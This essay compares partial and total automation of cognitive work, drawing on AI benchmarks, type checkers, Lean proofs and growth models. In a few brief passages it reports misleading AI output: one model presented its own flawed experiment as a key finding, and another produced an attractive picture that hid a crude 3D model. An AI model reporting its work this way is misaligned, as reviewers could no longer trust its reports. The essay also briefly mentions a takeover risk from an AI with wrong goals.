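# Which cognitive work matters most to automate first, and whether partial automation is easier to prepare for than total automation

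## What is the difference between automating some thinking and automating all of it?

Cognitive work is work, paid or unpaid, that produces a judgement, a plan, a text, a calculation or a piece of code. Deciding where a trench should run is cognitive work, but digging it is not. Pocket calculators replaced most arithmetic by hand long ago, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read and write ordinary language have since taken over many other pieces of cognitive work. Much of the argument about where this leads concerns the end point, when machines can do all of it. But there may be a long stretch before then, which raises the questions of which kinds of thinking would bring the most change if machines took them over first, and whether people can prepare more easily for machines doing some of the thinking than for machines doing all of it.

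Both questions depend on what "some" and "all" mean, and the words turn out to be slippery even for a single job.

### An accountant's week

Take an accountant at a small firm who works forty hours a week for a few dozen local businesses. A task is a unit of work with its own output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. This accountant's job has ten. (The hours are invented, and so is the software in the right-hand column.)

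| Task | Hours | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect receipts and invoices from clients | 4 | Nothing |
| Enter transactions in the ledger | 6 | Does the task |
| Match the ledger against bank statements | 5 | Does the task |
| Run clients' payrolls | 3 | Does the task |
| Prepare tax returns | 7 | Halves the time |
| Write monthly reports | 4 | Halves the time |
| Check a junior colleague's work | 3 | Nothing |
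| Decide how to treat unusual transactions | 2 | Nothing |
| Advise clients by phone | 4 | Nothing |
| Review and sign the final accounts | 2 | Nothing |

In partial automation, machines do some tasks, or part of a task, and people do the rest. Total automation means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

That definition depends on what machines can do, whether or not they are allowed to do it. A law that let only licensed humans sign accounts would keep accountants in work even if a machine could use better judgment for less money. The definition also covers tasks that nobody does yet, as well as the ten in the table. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test of AI systems on freelance projects, illustrates this with the people who once did calculations for a living. Electronic calculators replaced them, but could not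 do the other jobs they retrained for, because calculators have no general skills. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues argue that an AI system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have such skills and could learn new jobs as they arose. If so, people can move to other work under partial automation, at least for a while, but not under total automation.

The table's right-hand column mixes two things that people often confuse, a machine doing a task and a machine speeding up the person who does it. When software runs the payroll, the accountant no longer has to think about it, and the number of payrolls the firm can run doesn't depend on anyone's hours. When software drafts a tax return, the accountant is still responsible for it and has to check the draft and fix any mistakes. The draft cuts the work from seven hours to three and a half, so the firm can handle more returns, but the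 accountant's time still limits how many.

A machine can also make a task unnecessary instead of performing it. Suppose the clients' suppliers start to send invoices electronically, in a standard format, straight into the ledger. Then neither a person nor a machine has to collect paper invoices. Similarly, someone toasting bread over a fire has to judge how close to hold it and when to turn it, but a toaster changes the surroundings so that neither judgement is needed. Changes of this sort may need very little intelligence in the machine, but they often need cooperation (the suppliers all have to adopt the format), so a forecast based only on how clever AI systems have become will tend to miss them.

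### Exposure and complements

Studies of jobs often measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. The software in the table performs three of the accountant's ten tasks and speeds up two more, so the job's exposure is 50%. Counted by hours, it is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The software actually saves 19.5 hours, a little under half the week, minus the time the accountant spends checking its work. None of these figures is a forecast that the firm will need half as many accountants. Exposure measures only what a technology could do to existing tasks, and it leaves out electronic invoicing, which neither collects paper nor speeds up collecting it.

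A deeper problem with adding up tasks this way is that it treats them as separate. Many of them are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the others. The clients want signed accounts, so an error-free ledger that waits a month for a signature isn't worth much to them, and neither is a signature on accounts that nobody has prepared.

Suppose software takes over 38 hours of an accountant's 40-hour week, leaving only the final review and signature. With 95% of the work automated, the accountant can serve up to twenty times as many clients. If software then takes over the last two hours, that limit disappears, and the number of accounts the firm can finish depends on its computers and on how many clients want its services. If review and signing had been automated first, the same two hours would have saved only 5% of the week. The effect of automating a task depends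 heavily on which related tasks machines already do.

Not every pair of tasks is like this. Payroll depends little on the other nine tasks, so a firm could sell it alone. A clear monthly report may even partly replace the advice, because the client no longer needs to phone. How far the tasks in a job, or in a whole economy, can substitute for one another is an important factual question.

### Karnofsky and his critics

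The same arithmetic applies to science, where the stakes are larger. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays on why this might be the "most important century" in history. One of its central claims was that if AI could automate everything needed to advance science and technology, progress would speed up dramatically and lead to a future radically unlike the present. *Weak point in "most important century"*, which he wrote after readers had responded, sets out the objection he found most troubling.

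If AI could automate only 99% of what science needs, the remaining 1% could hold up everything else. For example, AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get regulators' permission. Even a system that could do all of a scientist's work would sometimes have to wait for an experiment to finish, because automation doesn't make cells in a dish grow faster. The difference between partial and total automation also matters for forecasts. Karnofsky's series relied on experts' estimates of when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The experts may have had in mind something slightly weaker, or machines with the intellect for every task that people would not trust with some of them. This seemingly small departure from the literal wording might make an enormous difference to the consequences.

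Karnofsky concedes nearly all of this. He thinks people could keep a few tasks, but the set would have to be quite small and limited to avoid slowing things down a lot. He also admits that he has not explained how each activity in science, including the waiting, could become fast or automatic.

Karnofsky replies that extreme automation need not extend to the whole economy. AI systems might only need to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. Each of these helps to make more of the others, so together they could produce explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power even if most other human occupations were not automated. He thinks this could give an AI system with the wrong goals access to dangerous quantities of energy and materials. If AI also found a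 way to speed up neuroscience, it could lead to "digital people", minds that run on computers.

Karnofsky's concession and his reply are compatible because they are about different things. The concession is that when activities depend on one another, a small gap in their automation can cancel most of the benefit. The reply is that the set of activities that has to be automated without gaps may be a small part of the economy. In the accountant's firm, software that did 90% of every task would leave a person involved in all ten, whereas software that did all of payroll and nothing else could run payroll for every business in the country, even though it would automate only 7.5% of the job by hours.

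The percentage of cognitive work that has been automated is a poor guide to the consequences. It is more useful to know which activities no longer involve any people, and whether those activities supply inputs to one another.

However, the concession also weakens the reply. If gaps are so costly, the small set must be free of them too, and Karnofsky's set does not look small once its requirements are listed. Making computers takes chip factories, which need chemicals, lenses, water, land, building permits and many suppliers. Mining is physical work. Unless robots and software cover all of these things, the loop still depends on people wherever there is a gap, and if they do cover them, the set includes a good part of heavy industry. (AI research itself, whose product is better AI, is a set with less physical work and the one that writers on AI mention most.) Karnofsky doesn't claim to have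 settled the matter. He expects further scrutiny to support his picture, partly because the set is limited in scope and partly because of many conversations with informed people, but he calls this less satisfying than a detailed account of which activities AI can automate.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Two efforts to measure how much of a job AI systems could do gave rather different impressions by the end of 2026.

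The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Most of them are past work by professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the client's brief and the input files, and human evaluators compare its output with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, by the standard of what a reasonable client would accept. Three evaluators vote on each project. An almost-finished project gets no credit, so the index measures whether AI can complete whole projects, not how much it helps people with them.

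In October 2025 the best system that Mazeika and colleagues tested, an agent called Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI systems' deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. One deliverable was an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. By mid-2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's launch announcement that November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

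Some of the rise came from improvements to the setup around the models. For the mid-2026 round, the Center gave each system up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. It also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, not far below the median human price, which matters for a definition of total automation that requires machines to do the work "more cheaply". People still had to judge the results. When the Center tried an automated judge on GPT-5.5's projects, it passed 17.9% of them, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but evaluators had to open the 3D file to see that the model supposedly shown in the picture was crude and untextured.

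Even a score of 100% on the index would not mean total automation. The index leaves out projects that involve talking with the client or working in a team, so it would not cover the accountant's phone advice or checking of a junior's work. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the index and two similar tests are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could do a digital profession from end to end. Each project comes with a brief that contains the necessary information, whereas much of the accountant's skill lies in working out what the brief should be.

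In a test closer to a real job, staff at the research group Epoch AI gave AI models tasks that they regularly do themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand as they would a colleague's. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

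A score of 82% does not mean that four-fifths of the job has been automated. Models may earn their marks on the easier items, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the previous month's round. In that round, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a pilot experiment that allowed the models under test so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Until the work is good enough to use as it stands, a person has to read all of it to catch such errors, so Karnofsky's gap also exists within a single task.

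Another reason there were no passes is that Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test. It did so because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

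## What does a type checker automate, and what does it leave to people?

Programmers have for decades used tools that automate part of their thinking. One of these, the static type checker, examines code before it runs and rejects operations applied to the wrong kind of data. This is a small part of the reasoning in programming, but the type checker does it so reliably that programmers don't review the checker's work, whereas Epoch AI's staff had to review the output of language models.

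### Checking a short function

A type is a kind of data, such as a number or a string (a piece of text). Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, give a small example in JavaScript, a language that runs on most web pages and has no static type checker of its own:

```
function addNumbers(x, y) {
  return x + y;
}
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));
```

The programmer wants to add two numbers but has put quotation marks around the zero, which makes it a string. JavaScript's plus sign also joins strings, so the program converts the 3 to a string, prints "30" and keeps running without an error message.

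Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow add type checking to JavaScript. To use either here, the programmer changes the first line to `function addNumbers(x: number, y: number)`. From these two labels, called annotations, the checker records that x and y are numbers. It has a rule that a number plus a number is a number, so it infers that `addNumbers` returns a number, although nobody wrote that down. It then compares the values in the last line's call with the types the function requires. The 3 is a number but "0" is a string, so the checker reports an error.

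The checker also uses inferred types in the rest of the program. If a later line stores the result of `addNumbers` in `total`, then `total` is a number, and the checker reports an error if code tries to convert it to uppercase, even in another file.

To get the same assurance by hand, a programmer would have to find every call to `addNumbers`, trace each argument back through other functions to its source, and repeat the work after each change to the code. None of these steps is hard, but a large program requires many of them. Nadeem's *Human-Centered Approach to Static-Analysis-Driven Developer Tools* describes static analysis, the family of techniques that includes type checking, as answering questions about what a program will do for all possible inputs without running it.

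The checker caught this error only because a person had stated that both values should be numbers. If a value has no annotation and TypeScript or Flow can't infer its type, they give it the type "any", which matches everything. A person also has to decide that the function should add. If the programmer had written `x - y` by mistake, the types would still have agreed and the check would have passed.

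### Why a checker gets some programs wrong

No type checker can reject exactly the programs that would misuse data and accept all the others. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, and a perfect type checker could be used to do this. If a line containing a type error is added to the end of a program that has none, the error happens only if the program reaches that line. A perfect checker would therefore reject the new program exactly when the original one stops.

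A type checker is sound if it never accepts a program that can produce the errors it checks for, and complete if it never rejects a program that is free of them. For a general-purpose language, no type checker that always finishes can be both.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of incompleteness. A function meant to check whether a piece of text is a whole number converts the text to a number, `num`, and passes it to `parseInt`, a built-in function that takes a string. TypeScript infers that `num` is a number and rejects the call. It accepts the same call with `num.toString()`, which turns the number back into a string first. JavaScript would have made that conversion anyway, so both programs give the same results. The rule makes no exception for such cases, so the programmer has to write a few extra characters to satisfy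 it.

TypeScript is also unsound because its designers wanted it to work smoothly with ordinary JavaScript. It removes the types after checking, so nothing verifies them while the program runs.

### How many real bugs it catches

Gao and colleagues estimated what share of real bugs a type checker would have stopped. They randomly selected 400 fixed bugs from JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they took the version just before the fix, added type annotations by hand to the code the fix had changed, and ran the type checkers Flow and TypeScript. Each checker reported an error for 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%), and together they caught 63.

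This probably understates what the checkers do in daily use. All the bugs in the test had reached public code, but a checker also catches mistakes that a programmer would otherwise have spent an hour finding in private. The test also favored the checkers in one way, because the annotators had seen the fix and knew where to look. Gao and colleagues reply that a team that used types throughout would already have written most of the annotations. An engineering manager at Microsoft told them that cutting bugs by 10% or more would be a "no-brainer" unless it did something like double development time.

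Static typing can slow development. Swizec's *The efficacy of TypeScript* describes a controlled experiment that Stefan Hanenberg ran in 2010 with two versions of one language. Students using the statically typed version wrote code more slowly than students using the other, and their code wasn't much better.

Of the 337 bugs that both checkers missed, 78% were failures to implement the specification, meaning that the program did not do what its developers intended. Another common group involved strings with the wrong content, such as an incorrect web address, which a type checker accepts because it is still a string. But better rules can allow a checker to catch more bugs. TypeScript 2.0 introduced a stricter option for values that might be missing, and this alone raised the number of bugs it detected from 38 to 60.

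### One file at a time

TypeScript supports gradual typing, which lets typed and untyped code run together, so a team with a large JavaScript program can convert one file, see whether it helps, and then go on to the next. Crichton (2018) argues that this matches how people write programs, starting with a rough idea and adding details, including types, as they become sure of them.

The team can start with the files where a mistake would do the most damage, such as those that handle payments. It can also abandon the conversion later, as the software company CircleCI did when it gave up gradual typing in the language Clojure after two years. Each converted file brings some benefit immediately, unlike the accountant's ledger, which was worth little to clients until someone had signed the accounts.

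A type checker is weakest at the border between typed and untyped files. *The Rational Programmer*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates this with a bank-account module in TypeScript whose deposit function accepts only numbers. An untyped JavaScript file calls the function with the word "pennies". No error appears, and the customer's balance becomes "100 pennies!" The annotations can also be wrong. Programmers often write type descriptions for untyped libraries that other people built, and researchers have found numerous flaws in these descriptions.

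The same article reports an experiment on how programmers might track down such faults. The experimenters used Typed Racket, a language that mixes typed and untyped code, and a collection of correct programs in which every piece had a typed and an untyped version. They planted one mismatch in each of tens of thousands of programs. An algorithm simulating the programmer then ran each program until it failed, replaced the untyped piece that the error message pointed to with its typed version, and repeated the process until the type checker exposed the fault or the messages stopped being useful.

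Following the error messages took significantly fewer swaps than converting pieces at random, and following messages that explicitly named a piece of code as at fault took the fewest. Extra runtime checks at the border between typed and untyped code helped a lot when the planted fault was a wrong annotation, but only a little when the bug was in the untyped code. Real programmers don't follow error messages so mechanically, and the experiment covered only one language. Still, it suggests that a team can use failures to choose which file to convert next.

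### From compilers to full verification

Type checkers, like compilers before them, have taken over part of programming. The first programmers wrote machine instructions and decided where in memory each number should go. From the 1950s they could write something closer to a formula and leave the translation to a compiler. Few programmers today could do that translation by hand, but this loss of skill does little harm while compilers so rarely make mistakes.

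A test that `addNumbers(3, 4)` gives 7 would catch a minus sign written in place of a plus, which a type checker can't, but it doesn't check other inputs. In full verification, someone writes an exact statement of what the program should do, called a specification, and a proof shows that the program meets it for every input.

| Tool | What people supply | What the machine establishes |
|---|---|---|
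| Compiler | A program in a readable language | A translation that the computer can run |
| Type checker | Types, where it can't infer them | Checked code is free of certain mismatches, apart from known loopholes |
| Tests | Inputs and the expected results | The program gives those results for those inputs |
| Full verification | A specification and, traditionally, a proof | The program meets the specification for every input |

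Full verification used to take far too much work for most software. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* cites a Microsoft project that took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 verified lines, or roughly four lines a day, which was fast for its time. Types and tests gave most teams nearly as much correctness for a small fraction of the effort.

Wayne also points out that people often can't say exactly what they want. A person can explain the difference between parks and birds by showing pictures, but turning that into a formal specification is very hard. Verification therefore tended to succeed where the goal was easy to state. For example, CompCert is a verified C compiler whose specification amounts to "never mistranslate a program".

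### Type checking code that AI writes

Type checkers suit AI-written code well. In the TypeScript that Mündler and colleagues collected from several language models, 94% of compilation errors were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves, now use such error messages to repair their work. *LACUNA* (2026) builds the check into the running program. When the program needs a missing piece of code, it requests the code from a language model, and the compiler checks whether the code has the type that the surrounding program requires. If it doesn't, the code never runs, and the model gets the error messages and can try again.

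Some evidence suggests that type checking saves repairs later. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) followed a software project in which a weaker, locally run model replaced a cloud service. The share of changes that were fixes rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in the project's Python code, which had no compile-time type checks, and from 41.7% to 63.3% in its TypeScript code. We would expect the smaller rise in TypeScript if its type checker caught many of the weaker model's errors before they became separate fixes. But this is a single case, and the difference between the two languages was not statistically significant within either period.

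Stopping errors even earlier, while a language model is writing the code, can lead to fewer working programs. A model writes code one token, or word fragment, at a time. Mündler and colleagues built a system that blocks any token that would make a correctly typed program impossible. They found that it cut compilation errors by more than half and increased the number of working programs by 3.5% to 5.5%. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) and found that the models wrote working programs more often without the system. On one set of problems, the best model succeeded 82.3% of the time without the constraint and 72.3% of the time with it.

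The blocking system did harm because it covered only part of TypeScript. For instance, it rejected any use of a function that the program defines further down, although TypeScript allows this. A model that had started a valid program of that kind had to continue with code it would rarely write, and often ran out of time. Biagiola and colleagues also used a simpler constraint that covered only grammar but accepted every valid program. This constraint improved results by 2.5% for a mid-sized model and by up to 54% for a very small one. These were all weak models by the standards of late 2026, and the stronger ones had less to gain.

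AI can write the annotations too, which removes much of the work that has put programmers off types. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) tested this by deleting the annotations from a sample of Python files and having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 restore them. About 93% came back correct. Ordinary static analysis cut requests to the model from 640 to 448 with no loss of accuracy. However, an annotation inferred from existing code may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. If a model saw the call `addNumbers(3, "0")` and labelled the second parameter a string, the checker would accept the bug.

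### Proofs that a type checker can check

One impressive use of type checking in 2026 was in mathematics, with Lean. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software that verifies proofs down to the basic rules of logic. It began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Lean's types can express much more than "number" or "string". A type can be "a list in ascending order" or even a whole mathematical statement, and a proof of that statement is a program of that type. For example, to prove that the square of any even whole number is even, you write a function that takes a whole number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n² is even. When a proof relies on an earlier theorem, it calls that theorem as a function, and Lean checks that the inputs have the right types, just as TypeScript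 does with the 3 and the "0". The check fails if a step applies a theorem about even numbers to a number that hasn't been proved even.

Turing's result doesn't prevent Lean from checking proofs, because Lean doesn't have to discover whether a statement is true. Someone else has to find the proof, and Lean then checks it mechanically.

Writing proofs in this form used to take a great deal of work. The formal version of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) calls AI translation of proofs into formal code "a practical reality".

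AI has also made verified software easier to produce. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, reports that a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used file compression library, to Lean and proved it correct. The theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) returns the original. It does not guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller, so a program that wrapped each file in the right format without compressing it could also satisfy the theorem. Someone still has to notice what the specification leaves out.

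The largest test of the method so far came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

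Lean code alongside a paper doesn't always prove what the paper claims. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a lesser result from the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI never said it had. A Lean statement can also be wrong in a small way. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended.

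A formal proof doesn't establish that the accompanying written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two arguments don't correspond. An AI system that translates a proof succeeds when Lean accepts the result, even if the system has changed the argument. The formal theorem still holds, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument have to check it themselves.

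Finally, the checker may contain bugs. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The false proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that does the final checking. A different bug let it pass an outdated version of an independent checker too, de Moura writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. By October Lean came with four additional kernels, de Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models, under heavy human supervision, wrote one of them and proved it consistent.

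### Where the comparison with AI misleads

Type checkers show that people can automate a narrow kind of thinking reliably and adopt the automation gradually. But much of their success comes from fixed rules. A type checker gives the same result on the same code every time, and programmers can find out in advance which errors it will miss and write tests for those. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its mistakes can occur anywhere. So the good record of type checkers is no reason to trust a language model that reviews code.

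A model that often makes mistakes can still be very useful when paired with a dependable checker that examines everything it produces with almost no effort, as Lean does with proofs. Most cognitive work has no such checker. Software can confirm that an accountant's ledger agrees with the bank statement, but the accountant may have to work through the whole question again to check an AI system's advice on an unusual transaction.

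Type checkers also make the division of labour look more permanent than it is. People still decide what programs are for, partly because a type checker can't. Language models can write the code, the annotations and the proof, and they have begun to write the specification as well. In 2026 an AI system from Axiom used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. When Xena discussed the proof in November, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's 26 exceptional cases. The author thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

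## How much does output rise when only some tasks are automated?

Software that did 95% of the accountant's work let one person serve up to twenty times as many clients. Whether a whole economy could gain as much depends on how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others. If σ is 0.3, firms use about 3% more of it relative to the others, so its share of their spending falls. If σ is 2, they use about 20% more, so its share rises. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1.

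### The production function

Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula to combine tasks into output. For a list of n tasks it is:

```
Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r + … + αₙYₙ^r)^(1/r),   where r = (σ − 1)/σ
```

Y is total output, and Y₁ is the amount of task 1 that gets done. The weight α₁ (alpha) reflects how important task 1 is. Z is anything that raises output across the board, such as a better allocation of resources among firms. The exponent r is negative when σ is below 1.

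People or machines can do each task:

```
Y₁ = a₁K₁ + b₁L₁
```

K₁ is the capital (machines, software and buildings) and L₁ the labour assigned to task 1. a₁ and b₁ are how much of the task one unit of capital and one unit of labour can do, respectively. Capital and labour are therefore perfect substitutes within a task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper, but different tasks remain complements.

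Suppose two tasks have weights of one half each, and σ is one half, so r is −1. If the firm does one unit of each task, output is 1. Doubling the first task raises output to 1.33, and multiplying it by a thousand raises output to 1.998. No amount of the first task will get output past 2 while the second stays at one unit. The second task is a weak link, meaning that it holds down total output because the other task can't make up for it. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, from 1993, is a well-known theory of weak links, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

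### Unlimited amounts of one task

How much would output rise if machines could supply unlimited amounts of one task and nothing else changed? Set Z to 1 and raise both sides of the production function to the power r:

```
Y^r = α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r + … + αₙYₙ^r
```

In a competitive market, each term's fraction of this sum equals the task's cost share, s, which is the fraction of total production cost spent on it. Because r is negative, a term shrinks as the amount of its task grows, and it vanishes when the amount becomes unlimited. The sum then falls to (1 − s) times its old value. Raising it to the power 1/r gives output again, so output has risen by a factor of

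```
(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))
```

When σ is one half, this is 1/(1 − s), so a task with a cost share of 2% raises output by about 2%. A share of 50% doubles output, and a share of 90% multiplies it by ten. At a σ of 1 or more, unlimited amounts of any one task would make output infinite, which is one reason to doubt that σ is that high.

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so "infinite software" would make Americans just 2% richer, according to Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk in May. The gain is under 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. But the 2% covers only what software does now. If free software also led every firm to automate its payroll, s would have to include the cost of payroll too.

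Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work. About two thirds of US income goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. Unlimited amounts of every cognitive task would then raise output by about 19% (they report 18%), roughly as much as nine years of 2% growth. In a later article, Jones puts cognitive labour at 50% of all inputs and also gets 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). With that share, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

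### When the freed workers move

These gains are small partly because the workers who used to do the task contribute nothing afterwards. In practice many of them would find other work. Suppose that all production uses labour, that everyone is equally good at every task, and that a fraction s of workers did the task that is now free. If they spread out over the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, which multiplies output by the same factor again. The total gain becomes

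```
(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))
```

| Cost share of the free task | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

The accountant is the extreme case, with a σ of zero. If the accountant went home after the two hours of final review, the firm would serve no more clients than before. The whole twentyfold gain comes from spending the other 38 hours on more reviews.

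Real workers can't move between jobs so freely. If everyone whose cognitive work had been automated took up physical work, and was as good at it as the people already there, labour in physical work would double while the number of trucks, tools and buildings stayed the same. With σ at 0.3 and capital earning the remaining third of income, the production function gives a gain of 48% instead of 19%. The assumption of equal skill is generous, since few office workers can do jobs such as rewiring a house.

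Both figures leave out the most important use of unlimited thinking, which is inventing better machines for all other work. Including it requires a model of growth over time.

### How much past growth came from automation

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that saw the arrival of electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of this growth came from machines taking over tasks. They measure growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of added workers and capital. It averaged 1.2% a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023.

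In their model, a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment of automation. A firm hands payroll to a machine once the machine becomes as cheap as the clerk, so on that day its costs stay the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the clerk barely does. Hence:

```
productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)
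```

The baseline is people's own improvement at their tasks plus growth in Z. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti start from labour productivity, which grew 2.3% a year after an adjustment for labour's share of income. They estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises their productivity by 1.7/(1 − σ), or 2.4% a year, which accounts for all of the 2.3% and leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital's share of income averaged 35%, and 35% of 3.6, minus 0.1, is about 1.2.

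A baseline near zero is plausible because the official figures already exclude the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a college graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, and they answer, "Probably not much better".

They then suppose that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving just as fast, but only at the third or so of tasks they already did. As those tasks become more abundant, people pay less for them, and capital's share of income falls almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. Productivity growth falls by about 1.0 percentage point a year, or 87%. In agriculture it falls by 28%. In industries where the data start in 1987, stopping automation that year would have removed 57% of productivity growth in motor vehicles and 20% in computers.

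These results rest on two main assumptions. First, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over earliest have, on average, above-average labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that ChatGPT can measure past automation. They asked its Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. For private business, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They call this their "heroic measurement", and in the January version of the paper they warned that ChatGPT's estimate was the key "weak link" in their results.

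The warning is fair. If σ is 0.1, the share of productivity growth lost by stopping automation in 1950 falls from 87% to 57%. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have declined. Automation still accounts for most growth at these values of σ, but that conclusion depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If that estimate is twice the true rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

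### Two simulations

To project future output, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They call this loop a flywheel.

In one simulation machines keep their historical advantage over people of 3.6 points a year. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the advantage was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. (An infinite income means only that the equations have stopped describing a possible economy.)

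Jones and Tonetti run each simulation twice, once with all tasks eventually automated and once with 3% of tasks never automated. Growth explodes under total automation, but if 3% of tasks are never automated, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slower simulation, however, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so people could not tell from economic growth during that time whether automation would end up partial or total.

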